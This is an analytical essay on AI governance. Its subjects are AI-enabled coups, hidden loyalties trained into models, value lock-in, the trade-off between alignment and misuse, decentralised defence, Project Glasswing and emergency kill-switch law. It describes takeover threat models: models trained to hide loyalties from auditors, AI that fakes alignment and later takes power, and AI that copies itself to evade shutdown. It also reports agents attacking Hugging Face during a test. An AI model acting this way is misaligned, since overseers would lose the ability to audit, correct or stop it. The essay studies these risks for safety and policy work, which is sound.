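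The head of state needs no robot army, and many of his early steps could be legal. Some sincere people recommend centralising AI for security, so opponents would have to object while their fears still sounded exaggerated. Both scenarios assume that one actor gets far ahead and that others react slowly, so they show how a coup could happen without showing that it is likely.

### Proposed safeguards

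*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes rules for AI systems, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways to give more people the power to intervene. The table matches the main safeguards to the risks they address and adds one way each could fail.

| Risk | Main safeguards | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Train AI systems to follow the law; divide command of military AI among several officials, possibly with a judicial veto | A leader changes the rules, or a war leads to rushed deployment |
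| Secret loyalties | Give outside auditors access to models, training data and code; have separate human teams control each stage of development; buy military AI from several developers | The developer's AI is too far ahead for the auditors to understand |
| Exclusive access | Disclose what internal models can do; share strategic abilities widely and dangerous ones with several trusted bodies; record and review their use | Sharing also helps terrorists or foreign rivals |

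A company's security would have to guard against its most senior people as well as outsiders. Several staff members could review every change to the training code. The company could also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keep copies in several safe places, so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered the model. This would not reveal a loyalty inserted before the fingerprint was taken, so auditors would also need to see the training process.

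A leader who wanted to seize power might remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this but gives reasons to think they would still help. Removing some of them takes the consent of more than one party. A government cannot, for example, rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone. Many potential usurpers may also be opportunists who would use an opening but never create one. And as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have a reason to support rules that protect them from each other.

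The last reason is persuasive only until one company or official has a clear lead and so knows who would benefit from weak rules. Relying on contracts to constrain governments is also optimistic, since a government can change suppliers or pass a law that overrides the terms. Contracts would constrain a head of state mainly where courts and legislatures were still willing to enforce them.

### Why such rule might never end

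Most tyrannies have ended, and the reasons help in judging whether an AI-backed one would. The economist Bryan Caplan examined them in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. As 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his account, past totalitarian regimes ended through defeat by foreign powers or through succession. Germany's enemies destroyed the Nazi regime. Stalin and Mao died in office, and their successors relaxed the systems they had built.

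Succession endangers a regime because a new leader may not share the old one's beliefs, or may gain support by repudiating them. Dissent is also a danger, and Caplan considered how future technology might let a regime identify potential dissidents in advance or prolong its leader's life. Foreign rivals threaten a regime with force and show its subjects that other people live better. Tim Worstall, one of Caplan's readers, asked in a comment on Econlib (2005) who under a totalitarian world government would know what to compare it with. He cited ancient Egypt as a state that lasted thousands of years without outside pressure, though Egypt went through several collapses and periods of foreign rule.

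Caplan put the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5 per cent. He presented the estimate cautiously, mentioning the "complexity and guesswork" involved and saying he would "hazard" an answer (Econlib, 2008). It is one scholar's judgement, with no statistical record behind it. He also concluded that people who turn to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could help bring about a greater danger. This is almost the reverse of Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the lack of a world government is part of what makes the world vulnerable.

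AI could weaken all the forces that Caplan described. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, would make it possible to preserve a set of values almost perfectly. People die, and those who follow them reinterpret their wishes, but a computer can store a detailed description of a goal in many places and correct any copying errors. AI systems pursuing that goal could check one another against the original and restart from a stored copy if they drifted. After a dictator died, AI officials with the same aims could keep governing, so the succession would not be left open.

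"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could probably pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would need enough economic and military power to defeat every challenger, so the conclusion applies to a world government or to a state that dominates all others. The paper argues that this is feasible but leaves open how likely anyone is to try it. The institution's values might even be good ones that a large majority had chosen. The argument matters to anyone worried about dictatorship because a mistake about who should rule might be impossible to correct.

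*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that reaching that position would still take several unlikely steps. A regime would have to gain control of a large part of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. The overview therefore ranks the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones. A coup in a country that leads in AI could combine these steps, because the same technology might give the coup's leader control at home, an advantage over foreign rivals and a way to make both last. But a large advantage over domestic rivals does not guarantee one over other states, especially those with nuclear weapons.

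### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Permanent rule of this kind requires AI that reliably does what the person controlling it wants, which is also what many safety researchers are trying to build. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this tension, calling an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. An aligned AGI would be less likely than a misaligned one to take power from humanity for its own purposes, but it would also be a dependable tool for a person who wanted to rule everyone else.

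Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument about takeover rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An AI pursuing a goal its designers never intended would therefore have a reason to seek power, and humans who might interfere would be an obstacle. One objection is that moderate power might serve most goals about as well as total power and take less effort to obtain. They reply that domination might take little effort for a sufficiently superior AI, and that goals with no natural limit would benefit from ever more resources. Another objection is that AI may act on a collection of learned habits instead of pursuing a single goal. They answer that a generally capable AI would be able to plan, and that training could also select for power-seeking habits. They consider the argument credible given current research, but not established.

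If an AGI is powerful enough to dominate humanity and obeys a few people, those people can misuse it to dominate humanity. To do this, they need the AGI to be aligned at least well enough to follow their plan. Giving more people an aligned AGI does not automatically remove the danger, because any one of them might try to subjugate the rest.

Suppose an AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its controllers want, with probability *a*. A misaligned AI takes over with probability *t*, and the controllers of an aligned AI use it to seize power with probability *u*. The total probability of catastrophe is (1 − *a*)*t* + *au*. With *t* at 50 per cent and *u* at 10 per cent, raising *a* from 50 to 90 per cent reduces the total from 30 to 14 per cent. With *u* at 60 per cent, the same improvement increases the total from 55 to 59 per cent. Better alignment reduces the danger only if *u* is lower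 than *t*. Someone who doubts that misaligned AI would seek power should therefore worry more about the people who control aligned AI.

This calculation assumes that aligned AI obeys whoever controls it, but developers could train it to refuse to help anyone seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore describe a trade-off that depends on circumstances, not an inescapable dilemma. They argue that alignment methods could in principle avoid increasing the risk of misuse, although many current methods plausibly increase it. They recommend AI that behaves reliably even when people try to manipulate it, control methods that limit what a misaligned system can do, and, above all, good governance.

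Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal, but it expects people to be reluctant to trust AI with such judgements. That reluctance would be reasonable, because a system that can overrule its commander when it believes an order is unlawful might also resist a legitimate order to shut down. Developers could reduce this risk by training the system to refuse to act but never to resist being switched off. However, a usurper who gained control of the off switch might use it to disable any system that refused to help.

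### One project as a single point of failure

A single national or international project would make all of these safeguards harder to apply. If one project knows far more than anyone else about creating and detecting secret loyalties, no outsider can check its work, and its own AI auditors may share the loyalty they are looking for. Several projects of similar ability could use their systems to monitor each other in sensitive settings. Forethought adds that a sole project would have less reason to share its best capabilities, because it would not be competing for customers. The army and the government would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

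Having multiple suppliers protects against this only if compromising one of them is not enough for a coup. Since a few battalions have sometimes overthrown governments, one compromised supplier out of three might be enough if its systems could disable or deter the others. In that case, adding suppliers would also add people able to attempt a coup. For multiple suppliers to be a safeguard, the other systems would need commanders able and willing to intervene. The designers of all the systems would also have to avoid using the same AI, because three weapons companies that relied on one AI developer would still have a single point of failure.

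Forethought acknowledges that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft, but it advises governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other risks. If they do build one, Forethought recommends a partnership with private companies over nationalisation, several organisations selling access to the models, and oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries. These measures would preserve some of the benefits of a single project, but giving more outsiders access would make it harder to keep secrets from spies.

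### Would a human seizure of power prevent an AI takeover?

Someone might accept a human dictator as the lesser evil if the dictator could keep AI under control. A sole ruler would have no domestic competitors to race against and a strong personal interest in remaining in charge. If foreign rivals were also defeated, the ruler could slow AI development for as long as safety required. If the ruler's AI systems were loyal, their loyalty would make an AI takeover harder.

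Seizing power would tend to remove the people and procedures that might reveal disloyal AI. A usurper would have to move quickly, keep outside auditors away and replace employees who might object. Training models to hide their loyalty to the usurper from inspectors would also make any hidden goals of the models' own harder to find. Forethought describes a possible outcome in which a leader carries out a successful coup with AI that only appears aligned, and the AI later takes power from the leader. AI that was obviously misaligned would be less likely to produce this outcome, because few people would risk using it.

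Fear that someone will seize power may also increase the risk before anyone does. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, teams take more risks when they regard a rival's success as a disaster. A developer who expects a rival to establish a dictatorship would see the rival's success that way. A human seizure of power seems more likely to increase the danger of AI takeover than to reduce it, at least until the new ruler can verify that the AI is loyal, and the ruler may give the AI control of the army before then.

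### When one developer pulls ahead

Competing developers can check one another as long as their abilities are similar. They can test each other's products, hire each other's unhappy employees and give the state an alternative supplier. Forethought expects the number of developers to fall because training costs are rising and because governments may merge them. A leading developer could also extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their work.

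A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI accelerates its own development. Suppose capability doubles every six months. A developer three months ahead then has about 1.4 times its rival's capability. If AI makes both developers progress ten times faster, capability doubles five times in three months, and the same lead gives the leader 32 times its rival's capability. These numbers are only illustrative, and measured capability need not translate directly into power. But the rival could be too far behind to detect hidden loyalties or defend its computers, even though it would reach the leader's current level in three months.

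Competition is weakest as a check when one developer has gained a decisive advantage, which is also when a coup would be most feasible. Sharing the leading developer's capabilities with outside auditors and public bodies would help, as would telling governments about internal models before release. Both measures depend on a government that can enforce them against that developer and will not take the capabilities for itself.

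### How experts ranked the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how this danger compares with others from AI. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, in which participants answered anonymously, saw the answers and reasons that others gave, and could then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Experts considered 24 kinds of risk but rated severity only for those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

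Power centralisation ranked fourth in average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, just below the three risks tied for first at 3.49. The experts gave it an average probability of 18 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 12 to 25 per cent) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. Misalignment received about 17 per cent. When all the participants chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

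The category behind these figures also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert worried about extreme inequality could rate it highly without expecting anyone to seize power. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, losses above 100 billion dollars, or damage to democracy on a global scale. Most such outcomes would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The 18 per cent for five years is compatible with Caplan's 5 per cent for a thousand years because he was estimating a much more extreme outcome.

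The participants were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting. Some had volunteered, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also note that 79 per cent of participants came from Europe or North America, and that experts disagreed especially strongly about risks, such as power centralisation, that have no historical frequency to guide an estimate. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how likely it is.

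The experts also estimated the risks if organisations and governments adopted practical, cost-effective measures. Their estimated probability of catastrophe fell from about 17 to 7 per cent for competition between developers and states, but only from 18 to 11 per cent for power centralisation. If they are right, a government that ended the competition by centralising AI would be replacing one problem with another that is harder to reduce. The comparison is rough because the survey did not specify the measures, so each expert could imagine different ones.

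## The case for many independent defenders

A society might avoid that exchange by reducing the danger without putting anyone in charge. Supporters of this approach want many people to have capable defensive tools, so that they can protect themselves and resist anyone among them who turns hostile. They share the fear of permanent dictatorship and also doubt that a central authority would be good at preventing disasters.

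### Defensive accelerationism

The best-known version of this case is Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, wrote it shortly after OpenAI's board tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five people had made a major decision based on secret information and at first refused to explain it. Buterin complained that far too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group extreme power and hoping that the group will use it wisely. He called his alternative d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves and discouraging those that mainly help attackers.

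He sorts the favoured technologies into four fields:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. Buterin thinks this disruption would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Biological defence includes air filtering, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions.
- Cyber defence includes software that confines an intruder to a small part of a machine, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens, for example, without revealing which citizens they are.
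- Information defence is for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. One example is Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X that favours notes approved by users from across the political spectrum.

Buterin also favours defence for a political reason. Switzerland could give its cantons great power and settle major questions by referendum partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. Buterin credits Swiss political strategy as well as the mountains, so the example supports only the modest claim that easy defence makes free government easier to keep.

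These technologies must work without a trusted central authority because that authority may be the source of the danger. Buterin's sequel, *d/acc* (2025), takes its examples from Covid. Research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, although its origin remains disputed, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. An air filter would have protected people regardless of where the virus came from or what the authorities believed about how it spread.

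People also have little trust in any single body to hold this much power. In 2023 Buterin used nine small online polls to ask whether people would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. The proposed monopolists included companies, governments and international bodies. A majority preferred the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of the nine. His followers don't represent the public, but the results suggest that even people who like technology may refuse to support a monopoly.

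### What Buterin would let governments halt

Buterin found especially persuasive the criticism that building all these defences could take decades, while dangerous AI might arrive within a few years. In his sequel, he therefore also considers how to slow the danger. He would begin with legal liability for the people who use, supply or develop AI that causes harm. He would also consider making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over during an attack, which would give them a reason to secure it.

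If liability proved too weak, he would support a way of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Every industrial-scale AI machine would contain a chip that stopped it unless it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so no government could exempt its own army. Consumer computers would not need the chip.

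This is a central authority, but a very narrow one, because the signing bodies could stop large-scale AI but not direct what anyone built with it. All three would have to sign, so any one of them could halt it everywhere. As with the three watchers described earlier, missed alarms would be rare and false alarms common. A body could also threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions, but carrying out the threat would shut down its friends' machines along with its enemies'.

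Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause stopgaps. He expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now, and a chip in industrial machines would then control much less. The pause is useful only if people use the time to build defences.

### Why restricted access can make a society brittle

Buterin takes superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, very seriously. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it is the right thing to plan for, but they reach a similar policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society makes shocks less likely to cause damage and limits the damage they do cause, rather than relying on preventing every shock.

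They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Nonproliferation works only while the restriction holds. If someone leaks a restricted model, or an adversary trains an equivalent one, people gain a dangerous ability that their targets have never had to defend against. The restriction may even have contributed to these weak defences by directing money and attention to guarding the model instead of protecting hospitals, laboratories and power grids.

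Restriction also leaves fewer models for everyone to use, which brings back the danger of a single point of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread widely among computers running Microsoft Windows because so many machines shared the same weaknesses. And if only a few companies could build the best models, only their employees would have the deep access that some safety research needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because enriched uranium is scarce. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control more and more research and publishing. They do accept modest restrictions that give defenders time to prepare.

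They acknowledge that their alternative, resilience, is hard to put into practice. It requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many schools, hospitals and small companies to improve their security. The American government is not known for organising such work well. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more quickly, which helps explain why restriction tempts even people who would prefer resilience.

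The more serious difficulty is that some of the measures in *AI as Normal Technology*, including open releases and wide access to defensive AI, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these cautiously and say governments should be ready to change course. They can accept the risk because they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that its true probability may be zero. They expect organisations to reject dangerous systems after trying them on minor tasks, before trusting them with important ones. However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important task. The attack shows that screening before deployment can itself cause harm, though not that a superintelligence would escape control.

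### Whether central control can lead to a decentralised future

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, that if people want power over AI to end up widely distributed, they must distribute it from the start. He doubts that those given strict control of AI for a few dangerous years would share it afterwards. He compares this plan to bloody revolutions, which often lead to authoritarian regimes.

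Barak does not think this will happen by itself. The Californian hobbyists of the 1970s could break the large computer companies' hold because computers were becoming small and cheap, whereas the most capable AI systems are becoming larger and more expensive. He worries that power will therefore pass by default to a few companies, or to the AI. He accepts that the risks are real, but recalls that American governments also used real threats, from Soviet spies to terrorists, to justify taking away freedoms, and that the public later decided it had given up too much.

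Barak's comparison is suggestive, but central restrictions sometimes end. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the American government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Independent courts could rule against the government in that case, but a body with the only superhuman AI might face no court able to enforce a ruling. His warning is therefore most convincing for the most extreme forms of control.

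Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both outright nationalisation and "soft" versions, such as Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies. Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas, and their successes and failures reveal which ones work. He argues that officials who co-owned the companies would instead choose which firms and technical solutions to support. He would address concerns about AI with broad taxes and rules that apply generally.

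The argument from discovery is strong where people can survive their mistakes. Many companies trying different ways to detect intruders will probably find better ones than a single ministry would. But in a market, people find out that an idea is bad when someone tries it, and they cannot learn that way from an experiment that kills everybody. Buterin's optimism has the same limit. He observes that newer technology often fixes problems that older technology caused, as happened with air pollution and the ozone layer, but those problems developed slowly enough for people to respond.

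### One software flaw under two arrangements

Suppose programmers have made the same mistake for decades in code that opens compressed files, and an attacker can use it to take over a computer. The mistake appears in 10,000 programs, and each needs its own patch. Only the best AI tool can find the mistake reliably.

In the first case, a single body holds the tool. Its staff find and confirm the flaws, then report them to the programs' maintainers, who write the patches. The staff's capacity limits the work to 100 programs a week, starting with the most widely used. Attackers have no comparable tool for 40 weeks. Then someone steals the tool, or a careless rival releases an equivalent. By then maintainers have fixed 4,000 programs, but 6,000 are still open to attack and will take another 60 weeks to fix.

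If thousands of defenders instead get the tool on the first day, each scans the software it owns or maintains, knowing which parts an outsider can reach. Nobody can vet so many users perfectly, so attackers also have the tool on the first day. Defenders patch 9,000 of the programs at a steady pace over four weeks. The remaining 1,000 stay unpatched for a year because their owners have no security staff or never hear of the problem. Attackers are most likely to reach those owners.

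The harm depends on how many programs are open to attack while attackers have the tool, and for how many weeks. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure in program-weeks.

| Arrangement | Programs open when attackers get the tool | Average time each stays open | Exposure in program-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 6,000 | 30 weeks | 180,000 |
| Thousands of defenders, 90% patch promptly | 10,000 | 7 weeks | 70,000 |
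| Thousands of defenders, 50% patch promptly | 10,000 | 27 weeks | 270,000 |

With these invented numbers, wide access is better if more than 68 per cent of the programs get a prompt patch. Below that, the single body does better, despite its slow queue, because it denies attackers the tool for 40 weeks. The calculation treats all programs as equally important, which biases the result towards wide access, since a single body would fix the most important ones first. But it also leaves out a danger of the single body, which would have a private list of thousands of ways into other people's computers and could use the list itself or lose it to a thief.

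A mixed approach might do better than either. The holder could give the tool first to the maintainers of the most important software, then to everyone else before attackers caught up.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something close to this in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release the model generally, but it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It promised them up to $100 million worth of use.

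The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both.

Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than how fast they could find them. According to figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted by the security site Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or about 6 per cent.

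*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, emphasises the low number of patches. It also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without giving details. If other models are as good, restricting Mythos gained defenders little time. The low number of patches is a weaker criticism, because the project was only six weeks old and people who find a flaw commonly keep it private for about 90 days while maintainers work on it.

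According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, the model rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as serious. Anthropic and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of them and confirmed more than 90 per cent. But the security company VulnCheck points out that a confirmed flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach, and that Claude assigned the severity ratings. It describes one set of findings that included three false positives, a harmless bug and one confirmed vulnerability. Maintainers have to spend time on every such report, whether or not it proves useful.

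The project supports part of each side's case. One company with a temporary lead could direct help to software that billions of people use, before rivals had a similar model. But the patches had to come from many separate maintainers, and central control of the tool did not increase the number of maintainers. Wider access might not help them either if it mainly produced more reports. It would help if the new users also wrote and tested patches, as many of the partners now do with Mythos.

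On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of defenders would probably need access to the best tools. The project then had about 200 members, at most 0.2 per cent of that number. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small public agencies remain poorly defended.

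Until then, Anthropic, a private company, had decided whose software was important enough to protect first. The company itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger programme, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. This makes the tool available to more people, but Anthropic still chooses who qualifies.

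### When an attacker needs only one success

The obvious objection to relying on many defenders is that an attacker needs only one weak target. If even one per cent of hospitals fail to patch their computers, a criminal can look for those hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have advantages of their own. Defenders can examine their systems from the inside and test software before releasing it, and a patch closes a flaw to every attacker at once. Automated tools have long been far better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders adopted them too, and software became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers could at one point bring down leading shopping sites. They do not expect this transition to be smooth.

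A successful intrusion also doesn't necessarily become a catastrophe. An attacker may have to get past several more barriers, and a hospital with good backups can recover. In biology, someone with dangerous instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether the instructions came from an AI or a library.

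Against some threats, a defence works even if many people fail to take part. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends because air filters slow the virus and 60 per cent of people wear masks when a detector finds it and stay at home if they test positive. Suppose each infected person would infect two others with the filters running, but 60 per cent stay at home and infect nobody. The average falls to 0.8, so the outbreak shrinks. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the average would be 1.2, and the outbreak would grow. Under these assumptions, 60 per cent participation is enough only if each infected person would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 others.

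The same objection applies to restricting access. The people guarding a dangerous model must stop every theft, leak and independent rediscovery, and a single failure can give an attacker permanent access to it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the whole policy. Neither side can promise a perfect defence, so a lot depends on what happens after the first failure.

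These replies work well for most cyberattacks, where damage is local and victims can rebuild. They are much weaker against a pathogen that spreads before anyone detects it, or an AI that disables its opponents before they can respond. In either case, nobody would have time to recover, and other defenders would help only if at least one of them could stop the attack.

### Many owners can still race

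Giving thousands of organisations defensive tools does not change the incentives of the companies that build those tools. The companies may still compete to train the most capable AI, and in the race model described earlier, adding competitors usually makes each one less careful.

Buterin does not expect a balance between many powerful AIs to maintain itself. Ethereum's developers have tried for years to prevent any single program from running most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to below 45, but only because people worked to reduce it. He fears that if AI can improve itself, the strongest system could pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance. He hopes people will eventually keep up by connecting their brains to computers, but that technology is far from ready to solve the problem of the next few years.

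A hospital with an excellent security tool can protect its own computers, but it cannot slow a company that is training a dangerous model. Liability would give that company a reason to be careful. Of Buterin's proposals, only the weekly signatures could stop all the large developers at once, and they would require the kind of central agreement that his other proposals are meant to avoid.

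## The case for divided authority with limited emergency powers

Buterin's weekly signatures would let three bodies stop every large AI machine but would not let them use the machines. Supporters of divided authority want government to work similarly. They think someone should be able to stop a dangerous AI system within hours, but that other bodies should be able to cancel the order, and that it should lapse unless those bodies renew it. Republics faced the same problem long before AI, because they had to give people exceptional power in a crisis and get it back afterwards.

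### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic normally had two consuls, who served one-year terms. In a crisis the Senate could ask them to appoint a dictator, who took command for a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) draws attention to two rules. A consul could not appoint himself, so the consuls lost power by declaring an emergency and had a reason to avoid declaring one. The dictator served for six months at most, and nobody could renew the term.

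Custom required a Roman dictator to resign as soon as he finished his task. He had the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. By Ackerman's count, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none overstayed or appointed another dictator on leaving. The surviving records do not always fit a strict six-month limit, but they show that most dictators gave up power quickly.

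Ackerman does not want to revive the Roman dictatorship. Roman aristocrats took turns governing, whereas modern voters choose experienced leaders, and it would be odd to replace a leader like Churchill just when the country needed him. But the rule against self-appointment could still be useful, because it prevents the person who declares an emergency from being the one who gains power by it.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

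Ackerman wrote his proposal after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the American government wanted to detain suspects without the usual evidence. He would let the executive act alone only until the legislature could meet and vote. After that, each renewal of the emergency powers would need a larger majority than the one before.

| Stage | How long it lasts | Support needed | Votes that can end it in a chamber of 100 |
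|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | None |
| First approval | Two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| First renewal | Two months | 60% | 41 |
| Second renewal | Two months | 70% | 31 |
| Each later renewal | Two months | 80% | 21 |

A governing party with 55 seats could keep an emergency going by itself for at most three and a half months, after which it would need votes from its opponents. Ackerman expects this to make a president behave more moderately from the start. The arrangement also helps legislators who are afraid of looking weak after an attack. They can vote for the emergency twice, when it would pass anyway, and then oppose extending it further.

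South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A simple majority of parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for three months, but every further extension needs 60 per cent. Ackerman points out that the African National Congress, which had recently won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5 per cent), could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's support. A threshold of 70 per cent would have prevented that. Israel requires only a simple majority to renew its emergency each year, and it has been in an official state of emergency since it was founded. According to *Permanent Emergency*, a study of constitutional design, renewal there has become routine.

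Ackerman argues against a fixed final date, even though it looks safer than rising majorities. Poland allows an emergency to last 90 days, with a single extension of 60, after which it must end. If the danger is still real at that point, officials will be tempted to break the law.

Requiring rising majorities also gives the executive a reason to hide its mistakes, since it needs its opponents' votes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and immediate access to every document. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the governing party would choose one of them. After the emergency, an inquest with an opposition majority would report within a year, and the state would compensate innocent people it had detained. Officials could not censor the press or change the basic laws governing the legislature,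 courts and executive.

### From terrorism to existential threats

Ackerman designed these limits for attacks that a state survives. He thought terrorists might kill millions of people but could not replace the American government, so the greater danger was a government that stayed too strong for too long. But he concedes that a blank cheque like Article 16 of the French constitution, which lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require, may be plausible in a struggle for survival. A president facing a runaway AI could therefore cite him in favour of unlimited power.

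He gives two reasons for the concession, and both are weaker for AI. The first is that the people who write a constitution cannot know which powers an unknown threat will require. With a runaway AI, they at least know that someone must be able to switch it off. This reason would regain its force if the AI had copied itself onto thousands of private computers, because officials would then want to search and seize far more than one company's machines. The second is that worrying about liberty in the long run seems a luxury when the state may collapse. But if AI could make a dictatorship permanent, losing liberty could itself be an existential catastrophe.

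Ackerman's trigger is harder to adapt. He requires an actual attack because everyone can see that it has happened. A president could nearly always claim a "clear and present danger", since security services always report serious threats and their reports are secret. But with an existential threat, waiting for the attack may be too late. One compromise is to act on a smaller incident, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, when it suggests that something worse may follow. This would work for dangers that cause minor failures first, but not for an AI system whose first visible failure was the catastrophe.

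### Who may stop what, and when

Legislators wrote most American states' emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but many of these laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They may let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (October 2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that legislatures should decide which of these powers apply to AI before a governor is tempted to use them all.

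Under this proposal, emergency powers would require an objective trigger, such as an AI attack on the power grid confirmed by a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's unverified warning would not be enough. A governor could act immediately, but the declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within, for example, 14 days. Every renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property. The Cato Institute has proposed a similar rule for presidential emergencies, which would end after about 20 days unless Congress approved them and could be renewed for no more than a year at a time.

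Klaassen and Frazier (2026) note in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want AI "kill switches", but that it remains unclear who may use one, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is clear only about who decides. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or disable a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* describes shutdowns ranging from unplugging one data centre to closing down the whole internet. An official who may do the first should not automatically be able to do the second.

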